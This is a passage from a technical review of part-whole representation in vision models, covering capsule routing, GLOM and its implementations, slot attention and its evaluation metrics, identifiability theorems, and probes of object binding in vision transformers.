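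Routing lowered accuracy in both pairs of capsule networks. Averaging over the image helped, but it discards the positions of features instead of using them to predict a whole.

Routing helped with overlapping digits, where a network has to group the strokes that belong to the same digit. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%, and CapsNet beat the convolutional network with average pooling. But a different convolutional network, with large detectors and no averaging, reached 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for the best CapsNet. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network performed best on every task.

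*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing methods with giving every whole an equal share. On CIFAR-10, dynamic routing with three rounds scored 88.4% and equal shares scored 90.9%. Only one of the five methods did better than equal shares, by 0.15 percentage points. However, a 34-layer convolutional network came before the capsules and may have done much of the recognition before routing began.

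Other evidence is more favourable to routing. Hinton and colleagues reported an error rate of 9.7% on smallNORB with one round of routing and 1.8% with three. The best open-source version improved from 86.2% accuracy with one round to 95.4% with two. Mitterreiter and colleagues write that equal shares worked better than routing, and their affNIST results support this. But among their 21 best models on CIFAR-10, routing always did at least as well as equal shares, and with three or four layers it sometimes did far better. Routing seems to help some networks train, even when the couplings it produces don't form a recognisable tree.

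### Replies and recent work

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only the original kind of routing, though they expect similar designs to have the same problems. In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) accept that capsule networks have failed to scale to modern tasks but think better training can help. They trained a capsule network to fill in hidden areas of images before training it on labels, which improved its results by 9% on Imagenette. This is a modest test of scale because Imagenette has only ten classes, though its images are the size of ImageNet's.

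Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, separated two tasks that earlier tests had combined: finding parts in an image and assembling them into wholes. They generated images of characters made of lines, so they knew every part and its pose. When trained on images, CapsNet needed more examples than a small convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. When given encodings of the parts from another network, both networks improved greatly and performed almost equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding parts, but it also had no clear advantage in assembling them, the task it was designed for.

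They then gave several other networks the exact poses of parts from one to three characters, in random order. A network with two or more layers of attention among the parts had less than a tenth of the error of any alternative. CapsNet wasn't in this comparison, but the finding fits with the stacked capsule autoencoder, which already used the same kind of attention network to propose objects. When Kosiorek and colleagues replaced that network with a simpler one, the autoencoder's accuracy on MNIST fell from 95% to 27%.

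Capsule research in 2025 and 2026 has continued mostly on small or specialised problems. *MSPCaps* (2025) combines capsules with a convolutional network that extracts features at several scales, and reports better results than other capsule networks. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) recognises fruit in four image collections and compares well with ten convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsules, claiming that they work especially well with little data, but Levi and van der Wilk found the opposite for CapsNet.

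These applications show that capsules can be useful classifiers, but they don't test whether the capsules represent parts. Hinton's later proposal, GLOM, drops routing, and *Modern GLOM* (2026) also removes the matrices that turn a part's pose into a vote.

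## How would GLOM represent a parse tree, and has it been made to work?

In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM (from the slang "glom together"), an image network in which groups of matching vectors would represent the nodes of a parse tree. He said he was presenting an idea, not a working system. GLOM keeps the principle that parts predict their wholes, but it does not reserve a capsule for each type of part, such as a nose.

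One reason for the change was that the types of part in a capsule network are fixed in advance, so a car headlight and an eye must be either the same type or different types. If one capsule represents both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, the network can't exploit the similarity between how a headlight relates to a car and how an eye relates to a face. GLOM represents the type of a part as a vector, so a headlight and an eye can have similar vectors without having the same one.

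### Columns and islands

GLOM divides an image into locations, such as patches, and gives each location a column of embeddings, one for each level of the tree. Locations that belong to the same thing should have the same vector at that thing's level. Hinton calls such a group an island. In the photograph of the woman, three patches might have these embeddings, with each letter standing for a vector:

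| Level | Patch on a nostril | Patch on the bridge of the nose | Patch on the upper lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | P | P | P |
| Face | F | F | F |
| Part | N | N | M |
| Sub-part | a | b | c |

Each island is a node in the parse tree. The nose is the island of patches with the vector N, and its parent is the face, the island those patches belong to one level up. GLOM therefore needs no pointers between nodes, and a new picture changes the islands but not the network's connections.

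The vector for a face includes its pose. Two faces pressed cheek to cheek have different poses, so they should form two islands, even if they belong to identical twins. GLOM assumes that a location contains at most one thing at each level, so it would have to handle a reflection in a shop window separately.

### One update

GLOM treats a still picture as a film of identical frames and revises its embeddings at every step. The new embedding at each level is a weighted average of four contributions:

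1. The bottom-up prediction, which a network computes from the embedding one level down in the same column.
2. The top-down prediction, which another network computes from the embedding one level up.
3. The previous embedding at the same level.
4. An average of what nearby columns hold at this level, weighted by attention.

Everything GLOM learns about objects is in the bottom-up and top-down networks, which are the same in every column. Its attention is based on scalar products, without separate queries, keys and values.

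A patch on the nose and a patch on the mouth have different part-level embeddings, which should stay different. As in a capsule network, GLOM predicts the face from each embedding, and the two predictions should be close if the nose and mouth belong to the same face. Attention then pulls the predictions closer.

Suppose each face-level embedding has only two numbers: (2, 0) for the nose patch, (2, 1) for the mouth patch and (−1, 1) for a patch of wall. With β = 1, the nose patch gives weights of about 0.50 to itself, 0.50 to the mouth patch and 0.001 to the wall. Its attention-weighted average is about (2.00, 0.50), and the mouth patch's is about (1.99, 0.73). If attention makes up half of the update and the other contributions still equal the old embeddings, the new embeddings are about (2.00, 0.25) for the nose and (2.00, 0.87) for the mouth, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.62.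 The wall patch gives 94% of its weight to itself and stays far from both.

The two vectors would never become identical if the bottom-up predictions didn't change, so Hinton proposed training both networks to predict the consensus of the four contributions. The part-level embeddings also change as GLOM settles, whereas the votes in capsule networks with EM routing stay fixed. At first, a circle that might be an eye gives only a vague prediction of the face. Once other parts have established where the face is, the top-down prediction can indicate which eye the circle is.

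The top-down network has to produce a nose vector at one location and a mouth vector at another from the same face vector, which it can do because it also receives the location. Hinton gives the simple example of a code (a, b) for a row of pixels whose brightness at position x is ax + b. With the code (2, 1), the pixels at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have brightnesses of 1, 3, 5 and 7, although all four share one code. Similarly, the top-down network can use the pose of the face to compute where on the face a location lies, and then predict the part there.

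### What Hinton claimed and what he left open

Hinton expected GLOM, if it worked, to make transformer-like systems much easier to interpret. He accepted that individual neurons might remain obscure. But he thought finding islands of nearly identical vectors should be "trivial", so a person could see how GLOM had parsed an image or how a similar model had parsed a sentence. The islands would show which patches the network groups together, but not what each group represents. The person would also have to decide how similar vectors must be to count as one island.

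Hinton left several design choices open. GLOM has a fixed number of levels, and he suggested about five, enough to go from a scene down to the pupil of an eye. To examine finer detail, the network would have to reassign its levels so that, for example, a face took the top level in place of the scene. This would be easier if all levels shared the same bottom-up and top-down networks, because a face would then have the same vector whether it was the whole scene or a small part of one. He thought sharing networks might suit vision but not the lower levels of language, where speech sounds and words have very different properties.

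Collapse is a more serious problem. Training neighbouring embeddings to be similar can make all embeddings nearly identical, which leaves one island and no tree. A common remedy, contrastive learning, also trains the network to keep certain pairs of embeddings apart, but someone has to choose the pairs. Two crops from one photograph may show different objects, so their object-level embeddings shouldn't match. Hinton hoped that letting each location select which neighbours to resemble would make collapse much less likely.

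### A test with ellipses

Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, built a simplified two-level version of GLOM. Its "images" contained one or two objects, each made of five ellipses. The objects were faces and sheep in some experiments and 20 random arrangements in others. A single ellipse could be almost any part, so the network had to use the spatial relations between ellipses.

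The network formed islands for two objects even when they overlapped heavily, but it failed without attention. Its errors in predicting the poses of objects and the details of ellipses were roughly 80 to 400 times lower than those of a fully connected autoencoder. When the researchers moved and resized one or two ellipses, it still identified the objects and nearly restored the originals. Its errors increased on rotations it hadn't seen in training.

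The network had a lot of help. It received the exact position, size and rotation of each ellipse instead of pixels, and its training included the correct type and pose of every object. So it had to assemble parts but not find them, and finding parts was CapsNet's main weakness in Levi and van der Wilk's tests. Culp and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer would have been a more informative comparison than the autoencoder.

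### Agglomerator

In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) applied GLOM's design to pixels. Their network, Agglomerator, has 72 million parameters and uses all four contributions to each update. They trained it on a single graphics processor, using images of at most 32 × 32 pixels with class labels but no part labels. The network divides each image among at most 64 columns.

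| Dataset | Agglomerator's error | Original capsule network's error | Error of a large pretrained vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB (toys) | 0.01% | 2.70% | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.30% | 0.25% | – |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 7.43% | 6.38% | – |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11.15% | 10.6% | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 40.97% | 82.00% | 6.75% |

Agglomerator did much better than the capsule network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but these scores measure classification, not parsing. In a shorter run on CIFAR-10, removing attention, the mechanism that is supposed to form islands, changed the error only from 12.8% to 12.7%, so a network of this design can evidently classify images without it.

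The evidence for islands is a few example images in which small groups of patches agree at the middle levels. At the top level, one island covers the object and another covers the background. Garau and colleagues didn't score the islands against labelled parts. They also found that Agglomerator places animals near other animals and vehicles near other vehicles, but this is evidence of a hierarchy of kinds rather than of parts and wholes.

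### Asynchronous Perception Machines

Modi and Rawat (2024), in *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, kept less of GLOM, leaving out the attention between columns. Their network compresses the image into one vector, adds a code for a location and passes the result through a small network that predicts the features there. It can process locations one at a time and in any order, because they don't exchange information. The design tests GLOM's idea that one vector can yield different features at different locations.

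The network has 25 million parameters and learns from a larger pretrained model, its teacher. For each test image, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 steps to match the teacher's summary of that image. With the largest teacher, the network classified 84.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 81.6% for the teacher alone. Because the network copies the teacher's summary of each image it classifies, we can learn little from this score about whether it has found parts.

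Modi and Rawat looked for islands by training the network on one image for 250 steps and plotting its features in two dimensions. They report that wholes broke into smaller parts as training went on. They present this as a qualitative result and give no score against labelled parts.

### Modern GLOM

In *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, Modi and Rawat (2026) report that their earlier network's internal representations collapsed when they trained it for ordinary supervised classification. Their attempts to segment images with it failed, and the design also collapsed when they considered several levels of the hierarchy.

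The new proposal represents the relation between a part and its whole by the angle between their vectors. Both vectors may rotate, but a "canonical lock" keeps the angle between them constant. If the angle were zero, the two levels would hold the same vector and the hierarchy would be lost. In small demonstrations with one whole and three parts, the part vectors settled at right angles to the whole after about 30 steps, or 60 if all the vectors started out identical.

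Right angles are weak evidence of a lock, because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the angle between two of them is typically within a degree or two of a right angle. Modi and Rawat raise this objection and answer that a network could learn any arrangement of vectors, but in all of these demonstrations the vectors end up at right angles.

They also trained the new network on CelebA-HQ, a collection of photographs of faces, using a five-level tree they defined. They give accuracies for one face.

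| Level | Classes | How the classes arise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | background, skin, hair and eight facial parts | 91.9% |
| 2 | 7 | eyes merge, eyebrows merge, and the lips and inner mouth become a mouth | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | eyes and eyebrows become the upper face; nose and mouth become the mid-face | 91.6% |
| 4 | 3 | skin, upper face and mid-face become the face | 96.9% |
| 5 | 2 | hair joins the face | 98.2% |

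This is a multi-level division of a real photograph, but the network didn't have to discover the tree, because it learned from labels at all five levels and the same merging rules apply to every face. An ordinary program that labelled the 11 classes at level 1 could fill in the other levels from a table. The network's five classifiers don't follow that table perfectly. If the accuracies are shares of pixels, at least 1.9% of pixels had the right class at level 1 and the wrong one at level 2. The labels also name classes and not individuals, so they wouldn't separate the eyes of two people in one picture.

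Modi and Rawat write that the network generalises to unseen images, but they defer their quantitative findings to a later paper.

### Binding by synchrony

Another line of work also represents grouping by the agreement of vectors, but it starts from the theory that neurons in the brain fire in sync when they represent features of the same object. In *Rotating Features for Object Discovery*, Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2023) turn each feature of a network into a small vector. The vector's length represents how strongly the feature is present, and its orientation represents which object the feature belongs to.

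Suppose a neuron receives three features of length 1, each weighted by 1/3, and the third points opposite to the other two. Adding the weighted vectors gives a length of 1/3, while adding their lengths gives 1. The network averages these two values to get 2/3, the same result as if the third feature were absent. Features of another object can therefore drop out of the calculation.

An earlier version with two-dimensional features failed on images of four simple shapes. Löwe and colleagues separated all four perfectly by using six or more dimensions. For photographs, they applied the method to features from a pretrained vision transformer.

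Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced AKOrN, which builds synchrony into the neurons themselves. It adapts the Kuramoto model, in which an oscillator with angle θᵢ changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. If Jᵢⱼ is positive, an oscillator slightly behind its neighbour speeds up and one slightly ahead slows down, so the two tend to align. A negative connection pushes them towards opposite angles. AKOrN replaces each angle with a vector of length 1 and learns the connections.

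AKOrN, trained only on ImageNet, also found objects in two other photo collections, Pascal VOC and COCO. Miyato and colleagues matched its groups of patches to labelled objects and scored the overlap out of 100. AKOrN scored 52.0 on Pascal VOC, ahead of the next-best model's 50.4, and 31.3 on COCO, behind the best model's 35.0.

These scores are for whole objects. A parse tree needs more than one grouping, since the woman's nose and mouth should be grouped together at the level of the face but separated at the level of its parts. GLOM would use a separate vector for each level. AKOrN's layers could perhaps hold different groupings too, but the test used only the last layer's output.

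### Does any of these systems recover trees from photographs?

None of these systems has been shown to recover multi-level trees from varied natural images. AKOrN was tested on the most varied images, but only at one level. Modern GLOM comes closest to handling several levels, but its designers supplied the tree. Agglomerator learned without part labels and formed islands at several levels, but nobody has measured how well those islands match the parts in its tiny photographs.

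A convincing test would use photographs with different parse trees, such as one of a person facing the camera and another of two people cheek to cheek with one eye hidden. It would score the islands at every level and also check that each eye lies within the right face, because a network could find every eye and every face but still place an eye in the wrong face.

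## How does slot attention separate objects, and does it reach their parts?

Slot attention solves a simpler problem than GLOM. It produces one set of vectors, called slots, rather than a tree, and the slots compete to represent the objects in a scene. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. It is the most widely used method in object-centric learning, which trains a network to represent a scene as separate objects, usually without labels.

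Unlike capsules, slots have no fixed type. They all share the same weights, so any slot can represent a face in one picture and a boat in the next.

### The algorithm

An image network first turns the picture into a list of vectors, one per patch, that record what is there and where. Slot attention then takes these steps:

1. Draw K slots at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the network has learned.
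2. Compute a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each patch i, and a query qⱼ from each slot j. Their score is Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ·qⱼ / √D, where D is the number of entries in a key.
3. Divide each patch among the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all the slots l.
4. Average the patch values for each slot: uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ vᵢ, with wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₙ aₙⱼ, where the sum runs over all the patches n.
5. Update each slot from its old value and uⱼ, using a gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old value to keep.

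Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, for three rounds in the original experiments. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, in which each point joins the nearest cluster and each cluster's centre moves to the average of its points. In slot attention, a patch can belong partly to several slots, and the network learns both the measure of similarity and the update.

The competition comes from step 3, where each patch's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if others lose some of theirs. Suppose there are two slots and three patches, two on a face and one on a wall.

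| Patch | Scores for slots 1 and 2 | Share taken by slot 1 | Share taken by slot 2 | Weight in slot 1's average | Weight in slot 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Face | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Wall | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

After one round, 94% of slot 1's new information comes from the face and 79% of slot 2's comes from the wall. The random start matters because the slots share all their weights. If they began with identical values, they would receive identical updates and never separate.

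The groups tend to match objects because the network is trained to reconstruct the image, not because these steps require it. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that shows where the picture applies. The network adds up the masked pictures, and training reduces the difference between their sum and the original image. A slot is only a short vector, so it works best when it covers pixels that are easy to describe together, such as those of a single red cube.

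### How to score a division

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a model's groups with labelled objects by checking whether both groupings put the same pairs of pixels together. A random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Researchers usually leave out background pixels and call the result foreground ARI.

On this measure, Locatello and colleagues' model scored 98.8 on rendered scenes with up to six simple solids and 91.3 on scenes of flat shapes. It scored 98.5 on the solids in greyscale, so it didn't depend on colour there, but only 69.4 on white shapes against a black background. The model also scored 99.5 on images of Tetris-like blocks, but Locatello and colleagues left out one of five training runs, in which it cut the images into stripes.

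A low ARI doesn't show whether a model has split objects or merged them. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, therefore measure precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of pixel pairs grouped by the model that belong to the same object, and recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same object that the model grouped.

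Two four-pixel objects contain 12 correct pairs of pixels in all. A model that merges the objects groups 28 pairs, so its precision is 12/28, or 43%, and its recall is 100%. A model that cuts each object in half groups only 4 pairs, all of them correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 33%. Zimmermann and colleagues also adjust both precision and recall for chance.

Another common measure, mean best overlap, finds the predicted mask that best matches each labelled region. It divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averages the results. The labelled regions can be individual objects or whole classes. With class regions, putting two people in one slot doesn't lower a model's score.

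### From rendered scenes to photographs

The original slot attention method fails on more realistic images. On MOVi-C, a collection of rendered scenes with scanned objects and detailed backgrounds, it had a foreground ARI of 43.8, the same score as cutting every image into regular blocks.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) traces the failure to reconstructing pixels, which rewards a model mainly for getting colours right. Its model, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs features from DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. These features vary less within an object than pixels do. DINOSAUR scored 68.6 on MOVi-C and was the first unsupervised model of this kind to find objects in varied photographs. A version that started from DINO's features but still reconstructed pixels produced stripes, so changing the target seems to have been essential.

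The table gives mean best overlap, out of 100, on Pascal VOC and COCO. Pascal VOC images often show a single large object, while COCO images show at least two and often dozens. SPOT, from 2024, trains a second model to copy the first model's masks. MUFASA is a 2026 addition to both DINOSAUR and SPOT.

| Model | VOC, objects | VOC, classes | COCO, objects | COCO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention (2020) | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
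| DINOSAUR (2022) | 44.0 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| SPOT (2024) | 48.1 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| DINOSAUR with MUFASA (2026) | 49.2 | 57.6 | 32.7 | 43.0 |
| SPOT with MUFASA (2026) | 51.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 45.5 |

*MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs slot attention separately on each of DINO's last four layers, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and combines each matched set into one slot. In one photograph, an earlier layer merges a person with a dog, and later layers separate them but add stray patches of background. The combined slots separate the person and dog more cleanly. The result is still a single set of slots, so the four layers are stages of processing rather than levels of a part-whole hierarchy.

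On COCO, scores for individual objects have barely changed since SPOT. DIAS, a slot model from 2025, scored 31.7. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that their models still tend to put several people into one slot, which they consider a general problem in object-centric learning. On Pascal VOC, AKOrN, which groups by synchrony, scored slightly higher for objects than any model in the table on a similar measure, so slots have no clear advantage there.

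The choice of decoder affects what counts as an object. DINOSAUR's scores in the table come from a transformer decoder that uses all the slots at once. A simpler decoder that decodes each slot separately lowered the score for classes on COCO from 39.7 to 30.9 but raised foreground ARI from 34.1 to 40.5, because it was better at separating objects of the same class.

Tian, Yang and colleagues argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) that slot models still rely too heavily on colour and texture. A varied background can then take up several slots, leaving too few for the objects in front of it. They add a component that learns, without labels, to distinguish foreground from background.

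### The number of slots sets the granularity

The number of slots is set before training and largely determines how finely the model divides a scene. Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tested slot attention in 225 configurations on rendered scenes that needed about 11 slots. With far too many slots in training, precision stayed high but recall fell, which means the model split objects. With too few, both fell, because the model merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training did not correct these errors, but if training had used about the right number, adding slots afterwards did little harm. A model for video and one that combines several views of a scene behaved similarly.

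The same effect appears in example photographs from COCO, where DINOSAUR grouped related objects when it had few slots and split objects into parts when it had many. The best number of slots was 7 for separating classes and 9 to 11 for separating individual objects. These are averages, and a crowded street needs more slots than a portrait.

The best number of slots also depends on the measure. On Pascal VOC, mean best overlap for objects rose from 34.2 with four slots to 44.0 with six, while foreground ARI fell from 29.6 to 24.8. MOVi-E has 11 to 23 objects per scene, so 11 slots are too few for most scenes. Yet when DINOSAUR used 24 slots instead of 11, its foreground ARI fell from 79.3 to 65.1, while its mean best overlap rose from 32.7 to 35.5. A model may therefore score higher on foreground ARI by merging objects.

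Even the right number of slots would not produce a tree of wholes and parts, because each patch's shares across the slots must add up to 1. If a nose slot takes all of a patch, a face slot gets none of it. One set of slots can therefore represent the face or its parts, but cannot fully represent both.

When DINOSAUR splits an object, the pieces in the published examples look like meaningful parts. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* illustrates this with three scenes but doesn't score the pieces against labelled parts. The masks are also coarse, at 14 × 14 patches, so a nostril would be too small to appear unless the face filled most of the picture.

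### Merging slots that share an object

One remedy is to start with plenty of slots and remove the duplicates. *MetaSlot* (2025) does this by comparing slots with a set of learned prototypes. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, compare the regions to which slots attend. If p and q list the shares of each patch taken by two slots, their overlap is

Σ pₙqₙ / Σ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ).

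The method merges the two slots that overlap most, recalculates the overlaps, and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Each merged slot is the average of the two, weighted by how much of the image each covered.

Suppose the earlier example had a third slot with the same scores as slot 1. Each of the two matching slots would take 0.47 of each face patch and 0.11 of the wall patch. Their overlap would be about 0.28, compared with 0.08 between either of them and the wall slot. With a threshold of 0.2, the matching slots would merge into one that takes 0.94 of each face patch and 0.21 of the wall patch.

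Merging slots during training raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap for objects from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal VOC and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C. Merging them only after training gave 46.0 on VOC. Switching off surplus slots without merging them had almost no effect on the score for classes, so the benefit comes from combining their contents. Foreground ARI on MOVi-E rose from 32.2 to 64.1, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues disregard that measure because it favours merging.

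Merging also made images easier to edit. When several slots shared an object, deleting one left pieces behind, but deleting the merged slot removed the whole object.

A person still chooses the granularity, though less directly, by setting one threshold for the whole dataset, and the model doesn't adapt it to each scene's structure. Merging also discards the pieces, some of which may be parts. The order of the merges would form a tree, with the original slots at the bottom and the merged ones above them. Chatzisavvas and colleagues use only the final slots, so their results don't show whether this tree would match an object's parts.

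### Slots at several levels

Hierarchical Slot Attention, the model in *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), divides the same picture in three ways by running three sets of slots on the same pretrained features. On COCO it uses two slots for foreground and background, six for categories such as people and cars, and 11 for individual objects. It learns from labelled masks for 10% of the training images. An additional training objective, alignment, encourages each finer slot to resemble one coarser slot.

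The model's ARI scores were 69.0, 55.2 and 47.1 at the three levels. SPOT, trained separately for each level, scored 27.5, 40.6 and 36.7 without labels and 52.2, 43.1 and 36.3 with the same share of labels.

| Training | Foreground and background | Categories | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor alignment | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| Alignment only | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| Labels only | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
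| Both | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Labels account for almost all of it, with very little due to alignment. The model scored 61.3, 50.4 and 46.3 even with labels for only 1% of the images.

Madan and colleagues also measured how well the levels nest, as they must in a tree, by calculating how much of each finer slot's attention falls within its best-matching coarser slot. Between individual objects and categories, the figure was 86.4% for their model and 81.9 to 86.3% for models trained separately at each level, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The separately trained models therefore divide a picture in ways that nest fairly well, even without training to do so. Some of the remaining mismatch may arise only because soft attention never falls quite to zero.

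None of the three levels separates objects into parts. The lowest level separates one person from another but not a face from a body. Grouping individual people as "people" is also closer to a hierarchy of kinds than to one of parts.

Madan and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of categories can't emerge without labels, because category names are human constructs. The argument is weaker for parts. The concave creases described by Hoffman and Richards mark off a nose even for someone who has no word for it. But geometry doesn't determine how many levels of parts people want or where they stop dividing. In one photograph, the model separated a skier's poles from the skier, and ARI counted this as an error because the labels didn't separate them.

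### What the theorems guarantee

Slot attention often finds objects, but its success in experiments doesn't explain when it must. Identifiability theorems state conditions under which any model that reconstructs the images perfectly has to recover the true objects. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, suppose that a function f produces each image from K vectors z₁, …, z_K, one for each object. They make two main assumptions about f:

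- Each pixel depends on at most one object. For every pixel n, the derivative ∂fₙ/∂zₖ is nonzero for at most one k.
- No object consists of independent pieces. However someone divides an object's pixels into two groups, the groups share some information about the object.

The model must also be invertible, have the right number of slots, and use a decoder that satisfies the first assumption. Brady and colleagues prove that each learned slot then contains all the information about exactly one object and none about the others. The order of the slots and the way each encodes its object remain arbitrary.

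Real photographs break the first assumption. A pixel in a shadow depends on both the object casting it and the surface it falls on, and a pixel seen through glass depends on the glass and what lies behind it. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a model that meets its conditions.

The second assumption matters most for parts. A woman's eyes and nose share the tilt of her head and the light on her face, so they don't vary independently. Under the theorem, they therefore share a single slot with the rest of her face. If her hat varied independently of her face, it would count as a separate object. The theorem guarantees the recovery of whole objects, but not of the hierarchy of parts within them.

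Later theorems relax or replace these conditions. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori et al., 2024) assumes a particular statistical distribution of slots instead of restricting each pixel to one object. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2024) lets objects affect one another, provided that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The same principle could in theory divide an object into its parts, since the parts of an eye may interact more closely with one another than with the mouth. But the theorem covers only one division at a time.

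### Are slots still needed?

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein and colleagues argue that segmentation models have largely achieved the field's goal of separating objects. In their method, a segmentation model trained on many outlined objects cuts the objects out of an image, and an ordinary image network then encodes each one separately. This method handles any number of objects and works on kinds of images that were absent from training. It clearly outperformed slot models in their tests of classification with misleading backgrounds. They conclude that researchers should focus on what separate representations of objects are useful for.

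One reason to study slot attention, even with segmentation models available, is to learn whether a network can discover objects without anyone outlining them. Segmentation models don't settle this, because people drew or checked many of the outlines those models learned from. This matters less to someone who only needs the objects, and Madan and colleagues' results suggest that a few labels help slot models too.

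Slots may also have practical advantages. *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (2025) compared DINOv2's patch features with slots built from them. Models using the slots were better at answering questions about new combinations of familiar properties. But this comparison didn't include objects cut out by a segmentation model, so it doesn't directly address Rubinstein and colleagues' argument.

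Segmentation models are ahead of slot attention on parts. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, can return three masks for a single click, typically for a whole, a part and a smaller part. A click on a shirt button might select the button, the shirt or the person wearing it. Meta gave the model several outputs because one click is often ambiguous, and trained it on masks of both wholes and parts. It therefore has several levels, while a set of slots has one. However, the masks are unlabeled, and a program would still have to assemble the masks from many clicks into a tree of wholes and parts.

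## Do ordinary vision transformers learn which patches belong together?

Slot attention makes slots compete for patches. Ordinary vision transformers have no such built-in mechanism, but they might still learn to group patches, since grouping the patches that show the same dog should help a network recognise the dog. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the embeddings of two patches whether both lie on the same object.

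### The same-object probe

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined objects and many of their parts. Let x and y be the embeddings of two patches, and let σ be a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The three main probes were:

- Linear: σ(w·x + w·y + b), which scores each patch separately and adds the scores.
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(Σ wₖxₖyₖ + b), which multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of y.
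- Full quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b), which can multiply any entry of x by any entry of y.

Training sets the weights w or W and the constant b.

A simple case shows why multiplication helps. Suppose each embedding is a single number, +1 for patches on one car and −1 for patches on another. With w = 1 and b = 0, the linear sum is 2 for two patches on the first car, −2 for two on the second and 0 for one on each. The mixed pair falls between the two same-car pairs, so no single cut-off separates it from both. Multiplying the embeddings gives 1 for both same-car pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, so a cut-off at 0 separates them.

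In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. It also beat probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an object and then compared the assignments. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Training | Best accuracy | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | matching views of an image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
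| DINOv2-Base | matching views of an image | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | matching views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | matching views of an image | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | matching images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

Compared with always answering "different", the probe on DINOv2-Large made 64% fewer errors, while the probe on MAE, the masked autoencoder, made only 14% fewer. The MAE probe also did slightly worse than a baseline that used a single cut-off for the distance between two embeddings (77.2%). Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on the training objective and does not come automatically with the transformer design.

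The researchers also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2-Large separated the cars, but later layers increasingly treated them as one object. A patch's location also became harder to read from its embedding in the later layers. This fits the idea that the network uses location to separate lookalikes and then discards the location information.

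### Differences between training methods

Other tests rank the training methods differently. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used the same kind of quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs placed close together. MAE reached 99.0% accuracy, the highest of their seven models. Rotating or shuffling the patches within each blob broke up its outline and lowered MAE's accuracy to 87.3%. Continuous outlines therefore help bind patches, in addition to nearness and similarity.

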